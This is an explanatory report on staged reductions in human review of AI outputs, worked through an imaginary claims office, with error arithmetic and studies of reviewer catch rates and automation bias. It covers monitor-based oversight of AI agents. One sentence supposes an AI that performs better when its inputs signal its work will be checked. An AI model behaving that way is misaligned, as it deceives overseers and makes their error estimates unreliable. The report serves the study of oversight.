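# Reducing human review of AI-assisted work in stages, and why results under full review may not hold afterwards

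## How human review is reduced in stages

Organisations that use AI systems to draft decisions, read medical images or write software often begin with full review, in which a person checks every output before it takes effect. As results come in, they reduce the checking in steps. People may check outputs only after they have taken effect, then only a sample, then only those that the system or a rule marks as doubtful. At each step, managers rely on figures collected when people were checking more, and those figures may not hold once people check less.

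Writers on AI governance usually describe the human role with a metaphor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. These terms are ambiguous, since a person on the loop may be able to stop a decision or may only read about it a week later. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this ambiguity creates regulatory uncertainty. A more exact description states which outputs a person checks, when, how closely, and for what purpose.

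### Why organisations reduce review

Human review costs money and takes up specialists' time. NICE, the body that assesses health technologies for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, describes an AI tool for suspected skin cancer called DERM, which clinics can use on its own or with a human second read. DERM costs £30 per referral. A second read by the company's dermatologist adds £17, while a review by NHS staff adds £8.20. Dermatologists are also scarce. According to NICE, urgent referrals for suspected cancer can delay appointments for people with other painful skin conditions, so the time specialists spend confirming that moles are harmless can make other patients wait longer.

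Delays matter most where the AI is fast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that sessions with its AI model Claude are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Some of that waiting is for instructions rather than review, but the pressure to remove human steps is the same. The paper explains this pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. Once a system drafts in seconds, nearly all the remaining time is human time, and each human step that a company removes speeds up the process by more than the last.

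A less comfortable reason to reduce review is that reviewers may add little. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone. But where the experiments also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples.) This only partly supports dropping the reviewer, because the human was the better performer in some of the experiments, many of the tasks had little to do with checking drafts, and only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came from experiments that tested the AI alone.

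### Five stages in one claims office

An imaginary insurance office decides 10,000 claims a month. An AI system reads each file and drafts a decision to pay, refuse or pay in part. In this example, 500 of the drafts are wrong, a raw error rate of 5%. The office does not know this rate, and how much it can learn about it depends on the stage of review.

| Stage | Claims a person checks each month | When | Does that person see the AI's draft? |
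|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | All 10,000 (examiners decide them unaided) | Before the decision takes effect | No |
| Full review | All 10,000 | Before | Yes |
| Retrospective review | All 10,000 | After | Yes |
| Sampled review | 1,000, drawn at random | After | Yes |
| Exception-only review | 600 that the AI or a rule flags | Before | Yes |

**Silent trial.** Examiners decide every claim as they always have, and the AI's drafts go into a file that they cannot open. This is a kind of parallel run, in which the AI and the existing human process handle the same cases and only the human result counts. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, give "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" as other names for a silent trial in medicine.

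The office learns how the system handles real claims, including faults that earlier tests would have missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports such a trial of a model that reads kidney ultrasound images of infants. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the model had scored 0.90 in development. It scored 0.50 on new patients, largely because their images were in a different file format. The clinicians had not seen the predictions, so the failure did not affect anyone's care.

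The office can also count how often the draft and the examiner differ, but it cannot treat each difference as an AI error, because the examiner may be wrong. To identify the AI's errors, it needs a reference answer, meaning a judgement or outcome that it treats as the truth. A senior examiner could rule on the disputed files and on some of the undisputed ones, since the AI and the examiner can make the same mistake. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies, and far fewer of them reported checking outputs against the truth on site than reported technical scores. A silent trial also cannot show how examiners will behave once they can see the drafts.

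**Full review.** The examiner now opens the draft and approves or changes it before the letter goes out. Suppose that examiners correct 400 of the 500 wrong drafts, a catch rate of 80%. The other 100 take effect, so the released error rate is 1% of all claims. If examiners leave the correct drafts alone, the office's records show 400 corrections and an agreement rate of 96%, which is the share of drafts that examiners accept. That 96% includes the 100 missed errors, which the office can't tell apart from correct decisions in its records. The office also no longer has an answer to each claim that a person reached without the AI, as it did during the silent trial.

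**Retrospective review.** Letters and payments go out at once, and examiners review the same 10,000 claims the following week. If they check as well as before, they find the same 400 errors. By then, some claimants have been wrongly refused or have spent money the office did not owe them, and the office cannot always put that right. But the office can now observe what happens when the 400 drafts that examiners would have corrected under full review take effect as the AI wrote them, including who telephones, who appeals and who never gets in touch.

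Examiners may not check as well as before. Changing a draft takes a few keystrokes, while reopening a settled claim means a letter and perhaps a dispute, so examiners may accept doubtful decisions that they would once have changed.

**Sampled review.** The office draws 1,000 claims at random, and examiners check them. About 50 will be wrong, and at the old catch rate the examiners will find about 40. The office can then estimate that examiners would find errors in 4% of all claims, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 5.4%. The interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for errors that examiners miss, and it is of little use if supervisors pick the claims instead of drawing them at random.

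The office knows roughly how many of the other 9,000 decisions are wrong, but not which ones, so it can no longer correct them individually. Rare faults also become hard to notice. If the system mishandles one unusual type of claim five times a month, a 10% sample will miss all five in about six months out of ten.

**Exception-only review.** The AI attaches a confidence score to each draft. An examiner reviews drafts with low scores, and all payments above a set sum, before release. Together these make up 600 claims a month, and the other 9,400 take effect without review. The office measures errors only among the 600, so it misses every small claim that the AI got wrong with high confidence. Even the figure for the 600 is hard to interpret, because fewer corrections to flagged drafts could mean that the drafts have improved or that the flag no longer picks out the bad ones.

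Complaints remain a source of information. In the UK, people can ask for a human to review a significant decision that a machine made alone, according to *What are the ADM safeguards?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator. But claimants who are overpaid have no reason to ask, unlike those who are underpaid.

The usual remedy is to spot-check unflagged cases at random. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) analyses how well this can work when an error is observable only if an expert audits that decision. The paper's simplest method audits every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, and audits each of the others with a small probability γ. If γ is 2%, each error found by a spot-check counts as 50, because it stands for those the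 experts did not look at. Such an error raises the threshold sharply, which sends more decisions to the experts, while an error among decisions already below the threshold lowers it slightly. The share of errors that escape audit then settles near a target that the organisation chooses, even if the confidence scores are poor. The gap between that share and the target is at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η sets how far the threshold moves at each step and n is the expected number of errors, so rarer spot-checks give a looser guarantee. The result also assumes that an expert who audits a wrong decision always corrects it, but the examiners in the claims office miss one in five of the errors they review.

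Some AI companies already use exception-only review for their own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and people check very little of the agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's disclosures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts.

### Timing, coverage, depth and independence

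"Less review" can refer to a change in when people check (timing), how many outputs they check (coverage), how much work goes into each check (depth), or whether the reviewer reaches a judgement apart from the AI's answer (independence). These can change separately. When the claims office goes from full to retrospective review, coverage stays at 100% and only the timing changes. Under exception-only review, people again check outputs before release, but coverage drops to 6%.

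The test for timing is whether a reviewer can still stop the individual decision, however many hours have passed. In an example from Baum and Laux, an organisation holds decisions back until a periodic batch review. The delay may be long, but the reviewer can still prevent each decision from taking effect. A weekly audit of decisions already in force can only improve later ones.

Managers set the timing and coverage of review in a written procedure, but its depth can decline without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose examiners spend six minutes on each draft, or 1,000 hours a month across the office. If the workload grows and six minutes become one, the records still show that a person approved every claim. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a similar case from recruitment. Software rates job applicants green, amber or red, and the hiring manager is trained to review all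 the scores but in practice concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, calls such sign-off ceremonial and distinguishes it from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. It notes repeated warnings in the literature that review of each output becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough.

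The depth of review can be measured, at least roughly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems write and test, includes among its indicators the median time per review and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. Seeded errors are known wrong outputs that managers place among the real ones.

Independence is harder to see from outside. Two examiners may hold the same post and approve the same drafts, even though one works out what the claim is worth before reading the draft and the other starts with the draft and looks for a reason to object. Baum and Laux make the general point that a person's place in the process does not determine whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it. The strictest safeguard is blind review, in which the reviewer judges the case without seeing the AI's output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends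 a weaker version, in which reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Both versions take more effort than ordinary checking, but they also protect the depth of review, because the reviewer has to work through the case in full instead of skimming a draft.

### Gates and rollbacks

A careful organisation sets written criteria in advance, called a gate, that must be met before it reduces review. A gate might require three months without a serious error, or a minimum agreement rate. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a minimum of 95% agreement between AI and physicians for certain medical pilots. A gate may also require a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The claims office might tolerate up to half a percentage point more wrong decisions in exchange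 for faster payment. Lighter review would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lay below half a point. Failing to find a difference would not be enough, since a small trial can easily miss a large difference.

A rollback restores an earlier, fuller level of review when results deteriorate. It applies only to new decisions, so the office would still have to recheck those it released under the reduced review. An office that has moved its examiners to other work cannot resume checking 10,000 drafts a month just because its procedure calls for it, and examiners who have seen only flagged claims for a year may be out of practice on ordinary ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore considers review effective only if reviewers can do the task unaided and practise it on a schedule.

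When the claims office reaches its first gate after full review, its evidence is a 96% agreement rate, measured while examiners reviewed every draft before it reached a claimant. After the gate, all 10,000 drafts take effect as the AI wrote them. When does a figure measured at one stage predict performance at the next?

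## The arithmetic of errors measured under full review

Figures collected under full review reflect the combined work of the AI and its reviewers. To predict what happens when the reviewers stop, the claims office has to separate the AI's raw error rate, e, from the reviewers' catch rate, c.

### Recorded, released and raw errors

If a share e of drafts are wrong and reviewers correct a share c of those, the error rate they record is e × c. The other wrong drafts take effect, so the released error rate is e × (1 − c). If review ends and nothing else changes, every wrong draft takes effect and the released error rate rises to e.

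In the claims office, e is 5%, or 500 wrong drafts among 10,000. Suppose examiners catch 60% of them instead of the 80% assumed earlier. They record 300 errors (3%) and release 200 (2%). When review ends, the office releases all 500, which is 2.5 times as many wrong decisions as before, although the AI has not become worse.

Without review, 5% of decisions would be wrong. This includes the 3% that examiners corrected in draft and the 2% that an audit found in the released letters. A manager who counts only the corrections would underestimate the error rate by two points, and one who counts only the audit findings would underestimate it by three.

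When review ends, the released rate rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c), which does not depend on e, so the increase is larger where the reviewers were better. Poor reviewers create a different problem, because they record only a small part of the errors. The four offices below all record errors in 3% of drafts.

| Catch rate | Raw error rate | Recorded | Released under review | Released after review ends | Increase |
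|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% | 3% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 10 times |
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 2.5 times |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 7% | 10% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 27% | 30% | 1.1 times |

All four would report an agreement rate of 97%, so nobody can tell from that figure alone which row an office is in. The same is true of the 91% and 97% agreement rates from Utah's medical pilots.

Trends are just as ambiguous. If examiners tire and their catch rate drops from 60% to 40%, recorded errors fall from 3% to 2% and agreement rises from 97% to 98%, but the share of work released with errors rises from 2% to 3%. An office that requires rising agreement before it reduces review could meet that requirement because its examiners have stopped reading carefully.

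The office also cannot work out c from its own files. Suppose complaints reveal 20 of the 200 missed errors. The office then knows of 320 errors, of which examiners caught 300, and calculates a catch rate of 94% when the true rate is 60%. Medical screening trials have the same difficulty with patients whose disease no test picks up. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* explains that these patients are counted as healthy instead of as cases, which inflates both the share of cases detected and the share of healthy people cleared. The first distortion can be large, while the second is usually negligible because healthy people are so numerous. Organisations therefore have to measure c separately, for instance with seeded errors.

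An average catch rate also doesn't show how much each kind of error will increase when review ends. Suppose 100 of the 500 wrong drafts are serious, such as a refusal after a house fire, and examiners catch 90 of those but only 210 of the 400 minor ones. The overall catch rate is still 60%. When review ends, uncaught minor errors roughly double, from 190 to 400, while uncaught serious errors increase tenfold, from 10 to 100.

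The formula extends to partial review before release. If h is the share of wrong drafts that people check, the released rate is e × (1 − h × c). Suppose the 600 claims flagged under exception-only review contain half of the wrong drafts. Examiners see 250 errors and correct 150, so the office releases the other 350, a rate of 3.5%. If the flag did no better than chance, the 600 claims would contain only 30 errors. Examiners would correct 18, and the released rate would be 4.8%, almost the same as with no review.

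### When reviewers change correct answers

The calculation so far assumes that examiners never change a correct draft. If they wrongly change a share f of correct drafts, the released error rate under review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. With f at 1%, examiners introduce errors into 95 of the 9,500 correct drafts. The office then releases 295 wrong decisions under review instead of 200, so ending review multiplies errors by 1.7 instead of 2.5.

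Removing review lowers the number of errors when examiners spoil more drafts than they rescue, which happens when (1 − e)f is greater than e × c. Examiners in the claims office rescue 300 drafts, so the break-even value of f is 300/9,500, or about 3.2%. If f were 4%, they would spoil 380 drafts, and the error rate in released work would be 5.8% with review and 5% without it.

A better AI can cause review to add more errors than it removes, even if the examiners do not change. Suppose a new version gets only 1% of claims wrong, while c stays at 60% and f at 1%. Examiners now correct 60 wrong drafts and spoil 99 right ones, so the office releases 139 errors with review and 100 without. With these examiners, review adds errors overall whenever the AI's raw error rate is below f/(c + f), about 1.6%. This counts every error equally, so an office might reasonably keep the examiners if the 60 corrected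 claims were house fires and the 99 spoiled ones were small overpayments.

Industrial engineers have studied this problem since at least 1975, when Case, Bennett and Schmidt published formulas for the quality of goods leaving a factory when inspectors both pass defective items and reject sound ones. *A Study on Overestimating a Given Fraction Defective by an Imperfect Inspector* (Yang and Chang, 2014) describes a Korean maker of display backlights whose managers suspected that inspectors were reporting too many defects. In field tests, an inspector wrongly rejected 0.86% of sound units and passed 4.5% of defective ones. At those rates, if one unit in 1,000 is defective, an inspector rejects about 95 of every 10,000 units, and about 86 of those 95 are sound. Yang and Chang also cite an earlier proof by Yang that inspecting and reworking products increases the number of defects when the initial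 defect rate is below a certain level.

False corrections also distort the recorded rate, which becomes ec + (1 − e)f. With f at 1%, examiners in the claims office record 395 errors, of which only 300 are real. The total is closer to the true 500 than 300 was, but only because the false corrections partly offset the missed errors. A recorded rate that matches the true rate therefore doesn't prove that the reviewing was good. In an example from Yang and Chang with a true defect rate of 5%, the least accurate of three inspectors reports exactly 5% because he rejects as many good items as he passes bad ones, while the two better inspectors report rates that are slightly off.

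An office that knows c and f can calculate the true error rate e from the recorded rate r, using e = (r − f)/(c − f). Here, that gives (3.95% − 1%)/(60% − 1%) = 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and applies it to AI systems that grade other AI systems. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the equivalent for human checkers and warns that even small human error rates produce a systematic bias, which checking more claims does not remove.

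The correction is only as accurate as the values of c and f. If the office believed its examiners caught 80% of errors, it would calculate a raw rate of 3.7%, so an office that overestimates its examiners will underestimate its AI's error rate. With few checked cases, the formula can also produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether AI recommenders name items that exist in a catalogue, had only three human labels of one kind for its film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The formula doesn't help when the reviewer reports no errors. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge recorded no defects in a batch of conversations where human review confirmed 23, and no adjustment of the zero count could recover them.

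### Reference answers that the AI has influenced

Many organisations score an AI by comparing its drafts with the final, human-approved versions. In the claims office, an error the examiner missed appears in both versions, so it counts as correct. The AI is right on 95% of claims but scores 97%, and it would score 100% if examiners approved every letter unread. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that an AI judge that marks every response correct likewise produces a perfect score, whatever the true accuracy.

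Contamination can occur even when reviewers are careful. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had people label 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, while another saw labels suggested by the AI model GPT-4. The researchers scored GPT-4's labels against each group's answers using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided group and 0.79 against the group that had seen them.

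The people who saw GPT-4's suggestions took no less time than the unaided group and failed comprehension questions at about the same rate. But they applied one label to 19 excerpts, compared with 4 in the unaided group. They were crowdworkers on a task with few clear right answers, and experts might resist suggestions better. Some of the suggestions may also have been better than the unaided group's labels. Even so, we can't infer from 0.79 how often GPT-4 would match people who had not seen its answer.

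A second reviewer does not solve the problem if both start from the AI's output. In a review of research on spinal cord stimulation, *From Pain Relief to Multidimensional Outcomes*, two authors separately checked 5,719 AI-assisted decisions about which papers to include. One changed 4 decisions and the other changed 9, with no overlap, so they still agreed on 99.8% of papers. If all 13 changes were right, there were at least 13 errors, of which the first reviewer caught 4 and the second caught 9. Because the two lists do not overlap, they give little idea of how many errors both reviewers missed.

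The remedy is blind review by whoever sets the reference answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the AI judge's verdict, which drew labellers towards that verdict. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the human annotators did not see the output of any automated evaluator. Even then, two people reading the same policy document found it hard to agree on whether an AI agent had complied with it.

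Independent reference answers can be wrong too, which can make a system's measured accuracy too high or too low. In the main example of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A system that is right half the time gets a score of 60% from this judge, and a system that is right 90% of the time gets 84%.

### Sending only the disagreements to a second reviewer

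When the AI and an examiner disagree, it seems sensible to ask someone senior who was right and correct the score. Suppose the claims office does this after its silent trial.

| AI and examiner | Claims | Does the senior examiner look? | The AI's decision is | The score counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,400 | No | Right | Right |
| Only the AI right | 100 | Yes | Right | Right |
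| Only the examiner right | 300 | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both wrong in the same way | 200 | No | Wrong | Right |

The AI agrees with examiners on 9,600 of 10,000 claims, or 96%. The senior examiner then rules on the 400 disputed files, makes no mistakes, and finds for the AI in 100 of them. The office now reports an accuracy of 97%, but the AI is right on only 95%, because it and the examiners gave the same wrong answer on 200 claims that she never reviewed. Since she sees only disagreements, her rulings can raise the AI's score but never lower it. If she had tossed a coin for each disputed file, the AI would have won about 200 of them and scored about 98%.

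Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A definitive test on the other nine shows that the new test was right about eight, which raises apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on, so the new test was right about only 212 of the 220, or 96.4%.

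Laboratories used the practice because newer DNA-based tests could detect infections that the older method, growing the organism in culture, had missed, and a comparison with culture counted those detections as errors. Some researchers argued that resolving the disputes left little bias in the estimated specificity, the share of uninfected people whom a test clears. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected that claim and called the method unscientific. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is, by an amount that depends on the accuracy of the tests involved. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* and a second organism, the new test detected 91% of infections with the second organism and cleared 96% of uninfected specimens. Retesting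 the disputed specimens raised both figures to 100%.

AI researchers have begun to use the same procedure. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked two AI models whether summaries of news articles contained unsupported claims. In one set of 235 summaries, both models agreed with the original human label on 194, and the researchers took those labels as true. Two people re-judged the other 41 after seeing the original label and both models' explanations. Cases they could not settle were decided by a vote among five labels, two of which came from the models being scored. The accuracy of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rose from 87.66% to 96.17%. Some of that gain could be real, since the original labels may well have contained mistakes, but the design cannot show how much, because the adjudicators had read the models' arguments and nobody rechecked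 the 194 agreed cases.

Disputed cases are still worth investigating because they show which side is right more often. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of retesting disputed specimens but leaves the original performance figures unchanged. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares AI judges, gives a score corrected on the disputed items but calls it a sensitivity analysis, "not a new accuracy".

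To estimate accuracy, the office also has to check some of the files on which there was agreement. If the senior examiner rules on a random 480 of the 9,600, she should find about 10 errors. Each represents 20 in the full set, so the estimate is the missing 200. It is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 110 to 360, but the method is right on average. According to the FDA, this works only if whoever resolves the cases applies a genuine reference standard; a second opinion of unknown quality adds little.

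### Conditions for carrying a figure over

Suppose the office has avoided these problems and has a sound estimate of e. The released rate after withdrawal will equal that estimate only if five conditions hold: the cases are the same, the system is the same, the reference answers were independent, errors do not carry over into later steps, and the people around the system behave as before.

An error rate measured in a pilot may not hold for a different mix of cases, and pilots often leave out difficult work. Suppose the AI gets 4% of simple claims and 14% of complex ones wrong. The overall error rate is 5% if one claim in ten is complex and 7% if three in ten are. The FDA warns that dropping hard cases from a study makes a test look too good. The estimated error rate will instead be too high if the office tested mainly on hard cases, or if it applies the error rate of flagged claims to unflagged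 ones. Agreement rates also change with the mix. When the FDA made the disease rarer in its 220-patient example, without changing either test, overall agreement rose from 95.9% to 97.5%, but agreement among patients who were positive on the older test fell from 90.9% to 76.8%.

Applying an error rate measured under full review to later work assumes that the system's version and behaviour stay the same. The FDA recommends testing the final version of a device under its final instructions for use. A supplier's update or a new prompt can raise or lower the error rate. Ending review can also change the system. If the AI was learning from examiners' corrections, it may stop adapting to new policies or new kinds of claim without them. An AI that performs better when its inputs indicate that its work will be checked would also do worse after review ends. In both cases, the earlier error rate is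 too optimistic.

**Independent reference answers.** If the people who set the reference answers have seen the AI's drafts, or tend to miss the same errors, the estimate of e is usually too low and errors will exceed it after review is withdrawn. The estimate can be too high if those people make mistakes that the AI does not, because the office then counts some correct drafts as AI errors.

Under full review, correcting an error also stops it from causing errors in later work. Suppose the AI reads the last decision on a customer's file before it drafts the next one, and a wrong decision there raises its chance of error to 30%. With review, 2% of the decisions on file are wrong, and the AI's error rate before correction is 5%. Without review, more wrong decisions stay on file and lead to further errors, and the rate settles at about 6%. The office measured the 5% correctly, but on files that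 examiners had been correcting. The effect is smaller if a later step stops some errors, for example if the payments team rejects impossible sums.

**Unchanged behaviour by the people around the system.** People adapt to the arrangement they work in. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts who labelled clinical text with software suggestions developed a sense of when the right label would be on the list. They did worse when the researchers had removed the right label, although their overall scores barely changed. In the claims office, clerks who relied on examiners to notice a missing document may go on sending incomplete files, and claimants may learn which wording gets a claim paid. Both would raise errors above the measured rate, but clerks who know that nobody will check after them may also take more care, which would reduce errors.

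## Studies of human reviewers checking AI output

The catch rate determines how much worse released work becomes when review ends. It varies widely in studies of reviewers, though the calculations so far treated it as fixed. The same person may catch most errors or only a few, depending on whether they see the AI's answer first, how often the AI is wrong and how much other work they have waiting.

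### Seeing the AI's answer first

In the best-known study, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

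| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as a caught error, the catch rates are about 20%, 25% and 46%. This measure can undercount caught errors, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong rating. Even with correct suggestions, the radiologists gave the right rating only about 80% of the time. Still, the most experienced group gave the wrong rating for more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion.

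Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It overlaps with anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by the first answer a person sees, whether or not it comes from a machine. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that participants became less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried.

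A reviewer who sees a wrong answer can do worse than one who sees no answer. The same paper cites earlier research in which incorrect prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate diagnosis much more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached alone. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and that showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

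An examiner in the claims office who decided 95% of claims correctly during the silent trial may therefore catch far fewer than 95% of the wrong drafts under full review.

The screen layout also affects reviewers' answers. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored far higher when judged against people who had seen its labels. Their preregistered experiment recruited 410 people across its different versions. Some saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text under the excerpt, some saw the same line with a note that it came from AI, and others saw the labels already highlighted in the form. The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of labellers also chose was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, depending on the layout. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted the labels in advance. People who saw suggestions also reported more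 confidence in their answers. An office would therefore be mistaken to treat unanimous or confident approval as a sign of accuracy.

One remedy, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends, is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. According to an article on human review by the AI company TinyFish, pathologists had to classify each slide themselves before seeing the system's finding in the work behind the FDA's authorisation of Paige Prostate, an AI tool for examining prostate tissue. Once a pathologist has written "benign", they have to deal with a conflicting finding that they could simply have accepted if they had seen it first.

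Another remedy is to hide the AI's answer when it is probably wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians who were deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. They worked alone, with inaccurate AI predictions, or with a system that withheld those predictions. Withholding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. Clinicians then gave unnecessary treatment only as often as when they worked alone, but they still left more patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have read the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The same could happen under exception-only review if examiners who spot-check unflagged claims assume those claims are sound.

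### Why a better AI can lower the catch rate

People tend to miss things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Volunteers who seldom found anything gave up each search sooner.

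Specialists at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

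When an AI improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose that examiners in the claims office miss errors at the same rates as the baggage volunteers. If the AI gets 10% of 10,000 claims wrong, they miss 160 of the 1,000 wrong drafts. If a new version gets only 1% wrong, they miss 30 of 100. The catch rate drops from 84% to 70%, but the office releases 30 wrong decisions instead of 160. The office would underestimate its missed errors if it assumed that the old catch rate still applied, because it would expect 16 instead of 30. Ending review would multiply released errors by 3.3 with the new version, compared with more than six with the old one.

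A good record may also lower the catch rate by making reviewers trust the AI more. Dratsch and colleagues began with 10 correct suggestions to build that trust, although their design does not show how much those 10 affected the results. An examiner who has approved sound drafts for six months has seen a much longer run of correct answers.

Neither search experiment involved AI drafts, and reading a claim file differs from scanning an image. Some evidence from AI drafts is more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes found one that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate a catch rate, but this case shows that reviewers can notice a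 rare mistake when it contradicts something they know.

Reviewers can also do well when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes with at least one such error, reviewers removed such errors from about seven in eight of the affected notes. The frequency of errors may not be the main reason, because a misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly, which makes the error easier to spot. According to the paper, omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In the claims office, an examiner might notice a wrong sum in a letter but miss that the letter ignores half of the claim.

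These results also suggest that if managers measure the catch rate with a test batch in which 30% of drafts are wrong, examiners will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would in a normal week, when 1% are wrong.

### When output grows faster than review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. These are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

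By the end, an active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month on average, up from 21. The company's total had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
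| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had kept the same standards and code quality had not changed, the number of reviews with comments should have grown with the workload. Silent approvals do not prove careless reading, however, because good code may need no comment, and the automated reviewers may have raised the obvious problems first, leaving less for people to say.

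The decline affected all the code, most likely because there was more of it to review. Reviewers do not seem to have taken less care over AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those the company had labelled as AI-authored were as likely as the others to receive a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval.

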